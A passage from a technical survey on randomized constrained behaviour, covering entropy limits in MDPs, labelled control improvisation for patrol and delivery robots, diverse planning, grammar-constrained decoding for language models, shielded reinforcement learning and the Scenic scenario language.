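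The two kinds of entropy can differ greatly. If one robot flips a fair coin every hour to choose between two rooms, and another flips a coin once and then stays put, each robot's position at any given hour has 1 bit of entropy. Over 24 hours, however, the first robot's path has 24 bits of entropy, while the second's has 1.

Akshay and colleagues look for a strategy that keeps the entropy below a threshold at every step after a warm-up period, whereas a patrol would need high entropy. One of their motivating examples is a model of drug absorption, where the distribution describes how many of the drug's molecules are in each state.

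This is much harder than maximizing path entropy, because even approximating the lowest achievable threshold is NP-hard. A fast algorithm would lead to fast randomized algorithms for many problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The proof represents a logical formula as an MDP. Most of the probability is divided equally among the variables, and the policy sends each variable's share to either "true" or "false". Each clause has a tiny share, which the policy sends to one of the three values that would satisfy the clause. If the formula can be true, every clause's share can go to a value that already receives a variable's share. If many clauses must fail, some of their shares end up in states that would otherwise be empty, which raises the entropy.

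This problem can also require strategies with memory, whereas Savas and colleagues show that maximizing path entropy does not if the maximum is finite. In an example with five states, every strategy that depends only on the current state has an entropy of at least 0.77 nats at some step. Alternating between two actions keeps the entropy at or below 0.73 nats at every step.

Randomizing can even help keep the entropy low. In another example, one action spreads the probability evenly over five states immediately, and the other does so one step later. Always choosing the same action gives a peak entropy of 2.32 bits. Flipping a coin to choose between them staggers the spreading and lowers the peak to 2.16 bits.

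Akshay and colleagues search for a strategy together with a proof that it is correct. The proof is a region of distributions, defined by linear inequalities, that the system has entered by the end of the warm-up and never leaves, and in which every distribution has low enough entropy. Checking a proposed strategy and region takes polynomial time, up to a small error in the threshold. The search is guaranteed to find a memoryless strategy with such a proof, if one exists, but only if a problem about real numbers and exponentials is decidable, which would follow from Schanuel's conjecture in number theory.

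For a three-state example with a warm-up of one step, the prototype found the best possible value, 0.68. For the five-state example that benefits from memory, it could guarantee only 1.10, although strategies without memory can achieve 0.77. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can solve the low-entropy problem in general, as well as the version that requires high entropy at every step, which a patrol would need.

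## Requiring diversity in the features that matter

When the two-room robot picks evenly among a million paths through the large room and a thousand through the small one, its path has the highest possible entropy, about 19.9 bits, but its choice of room has only about 0.01 bits. Lowering the cap on each path's probability can't fix this, since the lowest possible cap, 1 in 1,001,000, forces this distribution.

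Suppose the robot flips a fair coin to choose the room and then picks evenly among the paths through it. An intruder who guesses the room is now right only half the time. But the exact path becomes easier to guess, because each path through the small room now has a probability of 1 in 2,000, which lowers the min-entropy of the path from 19.9 bits to 11.

A designer could express the coin flip as two soft constraints, one for each room, but the general method for k soft constraints may have to handle 2^k groups of traces. *Labelled Control Improvisation* (Vin and Fremont, 2021) avoids this growth by giving every trace exactly one label, so k labels make only k groups. Gittis, Vin and Fremont then added costs and called the result labelled quantitative control improvisation.

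### Bounds on labels and costs

A problem of this kind has a hard specification and length limits, as before. It also has a label function, which assigns each trace a label, and a cost function, which assigns it a number. The improviser's distribution must meet four constraints:

- Hard constraint: every generated trace is allowed.
- Cost constraint: the expected cost is at most c.
- Randomness over labels: the probability of each label lies between a label floor and a label cap.
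- Randomness over traces: given the label, the probability of each trace lies between a trace floor and a trace cap. These two bounds can differ from label to label.

The cost constraint replaces the soft constraint. A soft constraint can require a cost of at most 5 with probability 0.9, but it treats a route of cost 6 the same as one of cost 100,000. Constraining expected cost accounts for the difference but still permits an occasional very high-cost route, so a designer who can't accept such routes has to exclude them in the hard specification.

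### The greedy construction

Gittis and colleagues decide whether a problem has a solution by building the cheapest distribution that meets the other three constraints and comparing its expected cost with c. The construction has two stages:

1. Within each label, give every trace its floor. Then raise traces to the cap, cheapest first, until the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Give every label its floor. Then raise labels to the cap, starting with the one that has the lowest expected cost, until the probabilities add up to 1.

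Their toy example uses three-bit strings with at least one 1. The cost of a string is its value as a binary number, and its label records whether it has an odd or even number of 1s. The trace floor is 0.1 and the trace cap is 0.5. The label floor is 0.2 and the label cap is 1.

| String | Label | Cost | Probability within label | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | Odd | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
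| 010 | Odd | 2 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 100 | Odd | 4 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 111 | Odd | 7 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 011 | Even | 3 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 101 | Even | 5 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 110 | Even | 6 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

In the odd label, the four floors add up to 0.4, leaving 0.6 to assign. The lowest-cost string, 001, gets 0.4 of that, which brings it to the cap, and 010 gets the other 0.2. The expected cost is 2.2. The same procedure gives the even label an expected cost of 4.1. Because the odd label has the lower expected cost, it gets all the probability left over from the label floors, for a total of 0.8, and the even label gets 0.2. The total expected cost is 0.8 × 2.2 + 0.2 × 4.1 = 2.58.

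No distribution that meets the bounds has a lower cost. Lowering the cost within a label would require moving probability from a higher-cost string to a lower-cost one. In the odd label, 001 is already at its maximum probability, 100 and 111 are at their minimum, and probability could move from 010 only to higher-cost strings. The same kind of limits apply within the even label. Moving probability between labels can't lower the cost either, because the even label is already at its minimum probability.

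The trace bounds apply after the label is known, so the lowest-cost distribution within each label is the same whatever the label probabilities are. Starting from any other valid distribution, we can therefore switch to the greedy distribution within each label, and then to the greedy label probabilities, without raising the cost at either step.

A solution exists exactly when the number of labels and the number of traces in each label fit their floors and caps, and the greedy cost is at most c. The example has a solution when c is 2.6 but not when it is 2.5. With no label floor, the lowest-cost distribution uses only odd strings and has a cost of 2.2, and requiring the probability to be split evenly between the labels raises the cost to 3.15.

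Real problems have too many traces to treat one at a time, so the algorithm for automata groups traces that share a label and a cost, counts the traces in each group, and samples evenly within it. If the cost builds up along the route, the automaton needs a copy of each state for every possible running total. Measuring travel time in seconds instead of minutes could make the automaton about 60 times larger. For Boolean formulas, Gittis and colleagues sort costs into ranges and estimate the size of each range with SAT-based counting. The hard constraint and the label bounds still hold exactly, but the cost and trace bounds hold approximately.

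### Maximizing entropy within the labels

Choosing a useful trace floor and cap for every label is laborious, but leaving them out allows poor solutions. Gittis and colleagues give an example with two labels, each of which must have probability 1/2. Each label has one trace of cost 1 and 1,000 traces of cost 2, and the expected cost must be at most 1.5. An improviser that produces only the two traces of cost 1 meets every constraint but has only 1 bit of entropy.

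Their maximum-entropy version drops the trace bounds and uses the distribution with the most entropy among those that meet the remaining constraints. In the example, it gives each low-cost trace a probability of 1/4 and spreads the other half evenly over the 2,000 high-cost traces, for about 7 bits. The two low-cost traces remain this likely because the cost limit requires them to have at least half of the probability between them. Finding the distribution is a convex optimization problem over the groups of traces, and it took negligible time in the experiments once the groups had been counted.

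### Varying the charging station

Gittis and colleagues tested the method on a delivery robot that crosses a grid, visits every drop-off point and recharges on the way. Its three charging stations are a windmill on a hill, a hydroelectric station by a river and a substation near the main road. Charging leaves the robot exposed for a while, so a route's label is the station it uses. Each station had to be used with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4.

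The 6×6 grid has on the order of ten million allowed routes, and the 7×7 grid has about a billion. The table gives the processor time needed to build a labelled improviser on a 64-core machine, with each run limited to 24 hours.

| Grid | Exact method | Approximate method |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 102 hours | 1.3 to 1.6 hours |
| 7×7 | Not finished | 2.4 to 3.1 hours |
| 8×8 | Not finished | Not finished |

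With the cores working in parallel, the 6×6 runs took 7.4 hours for the exact method and 20 to 24 minutes for the approximate one. The exact method was slow on the larger grid because its automata approached ten billion states. Once built, though, an exact improviser produced a route in a millisecond or less, while the approximate one needed about 20 seconds. The exact method would therefore be faster overall for generating more than about 1,300 routes on the 6×6 grid.

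The approximate method's guarantee for single routes was also weak. In the experiments, the requested cap on each route's probability was 1 in 100,000, but the method guaranteed a cap of only 1 in 1,000 at its tightest accuracy setting and 1 in 10 at its loosest.

On the 6×6 grid, the improviser without labels always charged at the substation because routes through it had the lowest cost. The labelled maximum-entropy improviser used the three stations almost equally, and its average cost was 21.4, compared with 8.7 for the improviser without labels.

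That comparison probably overstates how much varying the station adds to the cost. The unlabelled improviser minimized cost, whereas the labelled one maximized entropy and so took high-cost routes whenever they added variety. Its average cost was also well below the limit of 30, so the limit had no effect, and a low enough limit would have reduced the average. Comparing the unlabelled improviser with the lowest-cost labelled one would isolate the cost of using all three stations.

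### Who chooses the labels

The guarantee covers only the features that the designer labeled. In the delivery problem, the river has one low-cost bridge and two higher-cost fords, and the labels don't record where the robot crosses. An improviser that minimizes cost would tend to favor the bridge for the same reason it favored the substation, and an intruder could wait there instead.

Vin and Fremont's example is a robot that guards a museum with one wide main entrance and two narrow side entrances. Routes through the main entrance are shorter and more numerous, so without labels the robot would rarely check the sides. Labelling each patrol by the door the robot enters by gives three labels, but the robot could then leave by the same door every time. Labelling by both entrance and exit gives nine labels. If each of the nine has a probability between 1/11 and 1/7, each entrance has a probability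 between 3/11 and 3/7. Requiring diversity across fine labels therefore also ensures it in the coarser features they determine, but not vice versa.

Diversity requirements are harder to satisfy when the labels are finer. Vin and Fremont warn that giving all nine labels a probability of exactly 1/9 might make it impossible to keep 75% of patrols within 30 squares, so they suggest the looser bounds. The number of labels also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 labels, and Gittis and colleagues leave problems with exponentially many labels to future work.

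The person who chooses the features is usually not the person they are meant to serve. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2026) generates varied plans for storytelling, town planning and a Super Mario level. It distinguishes the end user from the domain expert who sets the objectives, and the researchers played the expert themselves in all three cases. A writer or town planner could at least tell them that they had picked the wrong features, but a patrol's designer cannot ask the intruder, whose view is the one that matters.

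### Distance instead of labels

Another approach, which needs no list of features, is to require traces that are far apart. A common measure of distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two traces of equal length differ. The goal is then to find K traces that maximize either the total distance over all pairs or the minimum distance between any two.

These goals can favor different sets. The strings 0000, 0001, 1110 and 1111 have a total distance of 16, the maximum for four strings of this length, although they form two pairs of near-duplicates. The strings 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111 have the same total, but every pair differs in at least two positions.

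*Finding Diverse Strings and Longest Common Subsequences in a Graph* (Shida, Punzi and colleagues, 2024) proves how hard these problems are when an automaton without loops describes the allowed strings. For a fixed K, both take polynomial time. The algorithm follows K paths through the automaton at once and records the distances between them, so its running time grows steeply with K. If K is part of the input, both problems are NP-hard, even for strings of length 3. A polynomial-time method can get as close as desired to the largest total distance, but the paper leaves open how well any fast method can approximate the largest minimum distance.

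Even an optimal set may lack diversity in the features that matter. In *Behaviour Planning*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2024) compare two sets of three plans for planetary rovers, where the user cares about how many rovers a plan uses and in what order they collect samples. The first set scores higher on a measure based on the plans' actions (0.81 against 0.55), but it contains only two combinations of the user's features, while the second contains three. The example is tiny and was constructed to make this point, but it shows that a set whose plans are further apart can have less of the variety a user wants.

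Distance is more attractive when nobody knows which features matter. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) argues that plans far apart in their basic elements are likely to cover a wide range of unknown higher-level features too. It is reasonable to rely on this for a feature the designer forgot to label, but there is no guarantee. A set of distant traces also isn't a distribution. If a robot chooses among five very different routes, anyone who has learned all five can guess its choice correctly at least one time in five.

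### One plan for every combination of features

*Behaviour Planning* also offers a guarantee based on features. The user defines a grid with one dimension per feature, and each cell stands for one combination of values. The planner finds a plan, forbids every plan in the same cell, and searches again. If it runs until the solver proves that no plan remains, the user has one plan for every cell that is reachable within the length limit.

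This thoroughness meant that the new planner solved fewer tasks. It found five shortest plans for 213 of 1,450 planning tasks, while an older planner that forbids individual plans and their reorderings did so for 587. On the 183 tasks that both solved, the new planner's sets of plans covered 812 cells, compared with 614 for the older planner's.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses the same idea to generate scenarios for organizations that plan for several possible futures. In one case, the features record which of the 15 possible pairs of six countries are at war. Starting from the situation in January 2021 and using at most five events per scenario, the program found eight outcomes. The three wars that broke out among these countries by January 2026 each appear at the end of one of the scenarios. Even a complete set of scenarios covers only the features and events in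 the model. In a second case, the scenarios for the Suez Canal include its blockage in March 2021 but miss the factory stoppages of January 2024.

One plan per cell gives a tester variety, but a patrol also needs to choose randomly among the plans in each cell, which requires knowing how many there are. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) shows how to count plans by translating the planning task into a logical formula, so this method could be combined with the work on finding one plan per cell.

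Quality-diversity search fills a similar grid without needing a model that a solver can analyze. Its standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, repeatedly makes a random change to a stored solution, tests the result, and stores it if its cell is empty or holds a worse solution. A cell that stays empty may be impossible to fill, or the search may not have filled it yet.

Proofs about this kind of search exist for particular problems. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) proves that MAP-Elites efficiently finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) bounds the time MAP-Elites needs to find one good solution to certain selection problems, which guarantees quality but not coverage.

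Users normally choose the features by hand here too. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) instead learns them from how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. It summarizes these frequencies for each policy, and the distance between two summaries provably approaches a true measure of the difference in behavior as the number of samples and the size of the summaries grow. But the grid has room for only a few dimensions, so the method keeps the directions in which high-scoring policies vary most. It could therefore drop a feature that matters a great deal to an opponent but varies little among those policies.

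## Hard constraints on learned policies and language models

The methods so far derive a distribution from a specification. A neural network trained to steer a robot or write code already defines a distribution, and the designer usually wants to keep it while excluding every output that breaks a rule. Training alone rarely excludes them all, because a network normally gives every possible output a nonzero probability.

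A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It is therefore a policy whose actions are tokens, and the finished text is a trace. A hard constraint might require the text to be a valid database query.

### Blocking actions and tokens

The usual way to enforce a hard constraint on such a generator is to block every action that would make it impossible to satisfy the rules, then renormalize the remaining probabilities (scale them up so that they add up to 1). Reinforcement learning researchers call a program that blocks actions this way a shield. For language models, the same operation is called masking or constrained decoding.

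*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds shields from temporal logic specifications. The shield tracks the run with an automaton whose states are either safe or unsafe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines these automata so that a run that leaves the safe states can never return to them. The shield allows an action only if the agent can stay in the safe states whatever the environment does next. This requires a model of the environment, which the 2017 paper names as the method's main downside. As in reactive control improvisation, the guarantee holds only if the model is correct. The shield needs no knowledge of how the agent learns. In the 2017 experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better.

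Text generation has no adversary, so a token is acceptable if at least one valid completion exists. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser reads the unfinished text and returns the tokens the grammar allows next.

Most masks accept a token if it has a valid completion of any length, but real systems stop after a fixed number of tokens. A model can keep opening brackets, which the mask allows, and reach the limit before closing them. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, tested this on JSON function calls with a limit of 128 tokens. Ordinary masking produced valid output about 95% of the time. Their mask uses a table of which automaton states can still reach an accepting state within the remaining tokens, and its output was always valid. Compared with no mask, it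 slowed generation by 10%, and ordinary masking slowed it by 8%.

### How masking distorts the distribution

In the earlier example of three-bit strings without adjacent 1s, suppose a model chooses each bit by flipping a fair coin. A mask has to act only after a 1, when it forces the next bit to be 0.

| String | Model | Masked model | Model conditioned on the rule | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
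| 000 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/2 |

Conditioning on the rule means generating complete strings without a mask and keeping only the valid ones. *AdapTrack* (2025) states this formally as preserving the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid outputs. The model gives all five valid strings the same probability, so each should have probability 1/5 after conditioning. Masking makes the strings with a forced bit twice as likely as the others. The last column gives the factor that would correct this, the product of the probabilities that the mask left available at each step.

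The errors multiply as strings get longer. With 100 bits, the alternating string 1010...10 has 50 forced bits and the string of all zeros has none, so masking makes the first 2^50 (about 10^15) times as likely as the second. Typical strings also change, with about 33 of the 100 bits being 1s under masking, compared with about 28 under true conditioning.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to masking committing to a prefix even if most of its likely completions are errors. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give a five-bit example in which a string that starts with 1 can continue freely but one that starts with 0 must be 00000. There are 17 valid strings, so a fair-coin model conditioned on the rule produces 00000 with probability 1/17. The masked model produces it half the time, because it samples the first bit without accounting for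 what can follow. With 20 bits, the correct probability would be about 1 in 524,000, and masking would still give 1/2.

This matters for a cap on the probability of each trace. Conditioning multiplies the probability of every valid output by the same factor, 32/17 (about 1.9) in this example, while masking multiplies the probability of 00000 by 16. If the unmasked model respects a cap, a designer can use its overall rate of valid outputs to work out a cap for the conditioned model, but that rate isn't enough to work out one for the masked model. Neither operation adds variety to a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

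*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured the distortion by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For Qwen3-8B, an open language model, the distance between the masked and conditional distributions was 0.996 on strings of up to 16 balanced brackets. This case is extreme because the model had only about a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a valid string without a mask. On JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68.

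### What exact conditioning requires

To sample from the conditioned distribution one token at a time, a generator must multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unmasked model would go on to finish validly:

new probability of token y ∝ p(y) × Φ(y),

where p(y) is the model's probability for y and Φ(y) is the probability of a valid completion after y. In the three-bit example, Φ is 3/4 after an initial 0 and 1/2 after an initial 1. The first bit should therefore be 0 with probability 3/5, as in the walk that counts completions. Nie and colleagues prove that masking is exact only when Φ is the same for every allowed token.

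They also prove that computing Φ is #P-hard for context-free grammars, even if the model chooses each token independently. For a finite automaton and a fair-coin model, the table that counts completions is enough to compute Φ. The table is not enough for a language model, because the model's probabilities depend on the whole text so far, and two prefixes that share an automaton state can have very different chances of a valid ending.

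When there are few enough valid outputs to list, Φ can still be computed exactly, and doing so removed the distortion on the JSON formats. Estimating Φ with less computation had mixed results. With a toy model on the bracket strings, masking produced a distribution at a distance of 0.418 from the correct one. Looking one token ahead reduced this distance to 0.359 but increased the distortion on three JSON formats. Simulating eight continuations of each candidate token reduced the distance on brackets to 0.018 but required about 86 model runs per generated token.

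### Repairs by sampling

Rejection sampling gives the correct distribution without computing Φ, but valid outputs can be very rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) used the open model Llama-3.1-8B to generate 500 test scripts for the SQLite database, and only 2 followed the required grammar.

In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, an algorithm for matching the conditioned distribution, a goal they called grammar-aligned decoding. ASAp estimates the probability that each allowed prefix will lead to a valid output. It starts every estimate at 1 and lowers the estimates as it finds dead ends. They converge to the true values, but Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that this can take thousands of samples. On the SQLite task, ASAp's first 100 samples were further from the correct distribution than those from plain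 masking.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) records dead ends in a similar way but samples without a mask. Suppose the fair-coin model first produces 011. The sampler rejects it and removes its probability, which leaves seven equally likely strings. If the next draw is 110, the sampler removes everything that starts with 11. Only the five valid strings remain, each with probability 1/5, so the sampler rejects nothing after that. Any valid string drawn before then is also a correct sample, because removing invalid strings doesn't change the ratios between valid ones. The sampler also uses the grammar to find which other tokens were invalid at each position it passed. On one programming task, a single such check eliminated 128,255 of the 128,256 possible first tokens.

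For a test of XML software, this method needed 440 attempts to produce 100 valid files, while ordinary rejection sampling did not produce that many in 2,000. The method works poorly when invalid outputs have little in common. If the rule requires a particular token in position 20, each rejected text rules out only one of a huge number of ways to reach that position. With the SQL grammar in the prompt, no exact method produced 100 valid scripts within the limit with either Qwen model tested.

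Other repairs start from masked samples and correct them with the weights in the table. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which improves a sample through repeated random changes:

1. Generate a valid text with masking.
2. Cut it at a random position and generate a new ending, again with masking.
3. Accept or reject the new text at random, with a probability chosen so that the chain converges to the conditioned distribution.
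4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps and return the last text.

If the cut is always at the start, the acceptance probability is the new text's weight divided by the old one's, capped at 1. A chain at 000 accepts a move to 010 half the time, while a chain at 010 always accepts a move to 000, which offsets the excess of 010 among masked samples. Every text is valid from the first step, so stopping early affects only the distribution. After ten steps, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, was 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than for masking, depending on where the chain made its cuts.

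Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the text is unfinished. It extends several partial texts, called particles, in parallel and lowers a particle's weight whenever the mask blocks much of its probability. From time to time it copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) also uses the weights for checks too slow to run on every candidate token, such as executing unfinished code on a test case. On four tasks, including data science code and molecule design, small models with this method outperformed models more than eight times their size. The output approaches the correct distribution as the number of particles grows, but with a fixed number it remains approximate.

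Getting closer to the model's distribution also helped with fuzz testing, where sampled files serve as starting points for further random changes. With files from Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' best chain, the fuzzer covered 33.7% of SQLite's branches in an hour, compared with 28.3% for masking and 29.9% for ASAp. In Parys and colleagues' XML test, masking reached about 7,115 lines of code, the Monte Carlo chain 7,965 and their exact method 7,985, so most of the gain came from removing the worst of the distortion. Among Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' three chains, the ones closer to the model's distribution even had slightly lower coverage. A language model's distribution reflects its training data and the prompt, so there is no reason to expect it to be the best one for finding bugs.

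The correction improves accuracy on tasks with one right answer. Parys and colleagues' method answered 57.8% of a set of database questions correctly, while masking answered 52.5%. It needed only 1.11 attempts per question because the model usually wrote valid queries. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place and rewards good complete outputs. This teaches the model to work well under the mask but does not restore its original distribution.

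### Steering with a simpler model

Φ would be easy to compute if the language model had a small number of states. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and emits a token from each. Its future output depends only on its current hidden state, so a table with one entry for each pair of hidden state and automaton state gives the exact probability that the hidden Markov model will produce a valid completion. The method uses these probabilities to estimate Φ and multiplies the language model's token probabilities by the estimates. Sampling n tokens takes time proportional to nmh^2, where m is the number of transitions in the automaton and h is the number of hidden states.

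The rule still holds exactly, because the table gives zero only to tokens with no valid completion. The distribution is approximate because the imitation is approximate. Dang and colleagues combine this method with sequential Monte Carlo to correct the error. With 16 particles, 71.6% of their JSON function calls were correct, compared with 69.7% for masking. Generation took 3 to 10 times as long as unconstrained generation, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model. On database questions, steering lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2% with a single particle and raised it from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight, so it helped there only with the correction step.

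Dang and colleagues also support nondeterministic automata. Their automaton for database queries had about 32,000 states, while the computer ran out of memory building the deterministic version. With a nondeterministic automaton, the table counts a text once for each accepting path, as in exact counting, and the particle weights must also correct for this. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) instead approximates the hidden Markov model's completion probability to within a chosen tolerance. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to deterministic pushdown automata, whose stack lets them track nested brackets.

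Estimating Φ may not require a full imitation of the language model. Özgü and colleagues use a small statistical model whose only inputs are the candidate token and the parser's state. They train it once per grammar on 1,000 unmasked samples, labeled by whether the finished text was valid. On 14 grammars for logical expressions, the average divergence was 4 to 5 times lower than with masking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. The evidence is weaker for database queries, which had only four examples, and plain masking was closer to the correct distribution on one of them.

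### Floors on chosen attributes

Conditioning reproduces the model's preferences, including its neglect of rare cases. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSynth*, address this for synthetic training data by separating the content of each example from its wording. The content is a plan, a list of yes-or-no attributes such as whether the example is about a person. The method works as follows:

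1. Compile the rules into a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that gives nonzero probability to the valid plans and no others.
2. Ask a large language model for example plans, discard the invalid ones, and fit the circuit's probabilities to the rest.
3. Change these probabilities as little as possible so that each chosen attribute appears with at least a specified probability.
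4. Sample a plan from the circuit and have a smaller language model write the text, with a mask that blocks words that contradict the plan.

On logic puzzles, every CircuitSynth output was valid, compared with 12.4% for an unconstrained language model and 81.2% for a method that divides the possible examples into a tree of categories. CircuitSynth covered 42.5% of rare combinations of attributes, and the tree method covered 18.5%. Without the compiled rules and the floors, 18.8% of outputs broke a rule. With the rules but no floors, no output broke a rule, but the divergence from the target distribution was 0.24 instead of 0.09.

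The floors resemble those of labelled control improvisation, except that attributes can overlap. They apply to the circuit's distribution, not to each batch of samples. If an attribute has a floor of 10%, a batch of 20 plans has up to a 12% chance of containing no example of it. The method doesn't cap the probability of any single plan, so the circuit could meet a floor by repeating a few plans. The final step uses ordinary masking, which can distort the wording but not the mix of plans. The circuit can become exponentially large when the rules connect many attributes.

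### Safety limits in reinforcement learning

Most constrained reinforcement learning makes a weaker promise than a shield. It limits expected cost, as the cost constraint of Gittis and colleagues does. If a crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes once in 100 runs is acceptable. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives a common form that also rewards entropy. In the notation used here, the agent maximizes

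expected reward + (1/theta) × entropy − penalty × (expected cost − limit).

Training raises the penalty while the expected cost is above the limit and lowers it, possibly to zero, while the cost is below. The agent can therefore break the limit while it learns, and it may still have occasional accidents after training. But the method needs no advance model of which actions are dangerous.

*Guardian* (2025) combines entropy with a hard constraint instead. A fixed test determines which actions are permissible in each state, and the agent maximizes reward and entropy using only those actions. The resulting distribution depends on whether the restriction is applied before or after training. An agent that learns to choose bits with maximum entropy and is shielded only afterward produces the same distorted distribution as the masked model. If it trains with the shield in place, the soft Bellman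 equations account for how many options each choice leaves, and all five strings have probability 1/5.

Entropy is also a common goal for exploration, in which an agent tries to visit many different states before it has a particular task. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) points out that methods without constraints can't guarantee the agent respects safety or resource limits. It cites Yang and Spaan, who maximize entropy under constraints to make this exploration safe. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) argues that cooperating agents under strict safety requirements shouldn't maximize the entropy of their actions, and proposes rewarding them for varied observations instead.

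*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion about random actions. Its agents maximize reward and entropy, with a penalty for failure, and they stay safe even when random disturbances to their actions are stronger than in training. This is probably because a state next to a cliff leaves few safe actions, and so little future entropy, which gives the agent a reason to keep its distance. The penalty has to be large enough for this to work, because falling off the cliff also adds variety to the agent's behavior.

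## Scenario languages and how they sample

A designer can only restrict or reweight a trained network's distribution, but someone testing an automated car in simulation often wants to write the distribution directly. For example, every test might need a pedestrian in front of the car, at varying distances and speeds. Scenic is a programming language for writing such distributions. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a scene as a configuration of objects in space. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and it can also define how the moving objects (agents) behave once the simulation starts.

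Fremont and colleagues describe bumper-to-bumper traffic in about 20 lines of Scenic, and each run of the program produces a different traffic jam. A user can also start from a single known failure and add random noise to it. Simpler methods give poor tests, because twelve cars placed uniformly at random would often face sideways or overlap, and fixing every coordinate by hand gives only one test.

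### A short program

This program puts a pedestrian on the road ahead of a car:

```
param map = localPath('town.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model

car_speed = Range(5, 15)
gap = Range(10, 50)

ego = new Car with behavior FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=car_speed)
walker = new Pedestrian ahead of ego by gap, with regionContainedIn road

require gap >= 2 * car_speed
require[0.8] gap <= 3 * car_speed
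```

The first two lines load a road map and a library that defines roads, cars and pedestrians. The next two draw a speed between 5 and 15 meters per second and a distance between 10 and 50 meters, with all values in each range equally likely. Scenic draws each variable once per scene, so `gap` has the same value wherever it appears.

The name `ego` marks the vehicle at the center of the test. The program gives it no position, so Scenic puts it at a random point on the road, facing along its lane. The line for the pedestrian sets a position relative to the car, so the author doesn't have to work out coordinates. The last part of that line puts the pedestrian on the road instead of the sidewalk.

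The first requirement, which is hard, is that the pedestrian must be at least two seconds away at the car's target speed. The second, which is soft, is that the pedestrian should be at most three seconds away at least 80% of the time. Scenic also has built-in hard requirements that every object lie inside its permitted region and that objects not overlap unless the author allows it.

### Conditioning on the requirements

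Scenic's *Scene Generation* defines a program's distribution in two steps. Running the program without its requirements gives a distribution over scenes. Discarding the scenes that violate a requirement and renormalizing the rest gives the final distribution. Masking only approximates this conditioning for language models, but Scenic does it exactly by rejection sampling, so the expected number of tries is one divided by the probability of accepting a scene.

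Suppose the road is long and straight, so that only the two written requirements matter. At speed v, the hard requirement allows gaps from 2v to 50 meters, or (50 − 2v)/40 of the range. This fraction averages 3/4 over all speeds. The two requirements together allow gaps from 2v to 3v, or v/40 of the range, which averages 1/4.

| Requirements enforced | Probability of acceptance | Expected tries | Average speed (m/s) |
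|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| Hard only | 3/4 | 1.33 | 9.4 |
| Hard and soft | 1/4 | 4 | 10.8 |

The requirements change the distribution of speeds, although the program draws them evenly. At 5 meters per second every gap meets the hard requirement, while at 15 only half do, so a speed of 5 becomes twice as likely as a speed of 15. Enforcing both requirements makes the fastest cars three times as likely as the slowest. An author who wants evenly distributed speeds could replace the requirements with `gap = car_speed * Range(2, 3)`. This version always meets both requirements, but it defines a different distribution.

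### When to decide on a soft requirement

Scenic enforces a soft requirement as a hard one, but only in some scenes. It makes this choice once per scene, then draws candidates until one passes. In the example, it enforces the three-second limit in 80% of scenes. A third of the other scenes meet the limit by chance, so it holds in about 87% overall. Scenic's *Statements Reference* accordingly describes the number in brackets as a minimum.

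The formal definition in Fremont's thesis gives a different result because it makes the decision part of the program's execution, so a rejection discards the decision too. Runs that enforce the limit and pass have probability 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.20, and runs that don't enforce it and pass have probability 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.15. Scenes within the limit account for 0.25 of the combined 0.35, or 71%, which is below the requested 80%.

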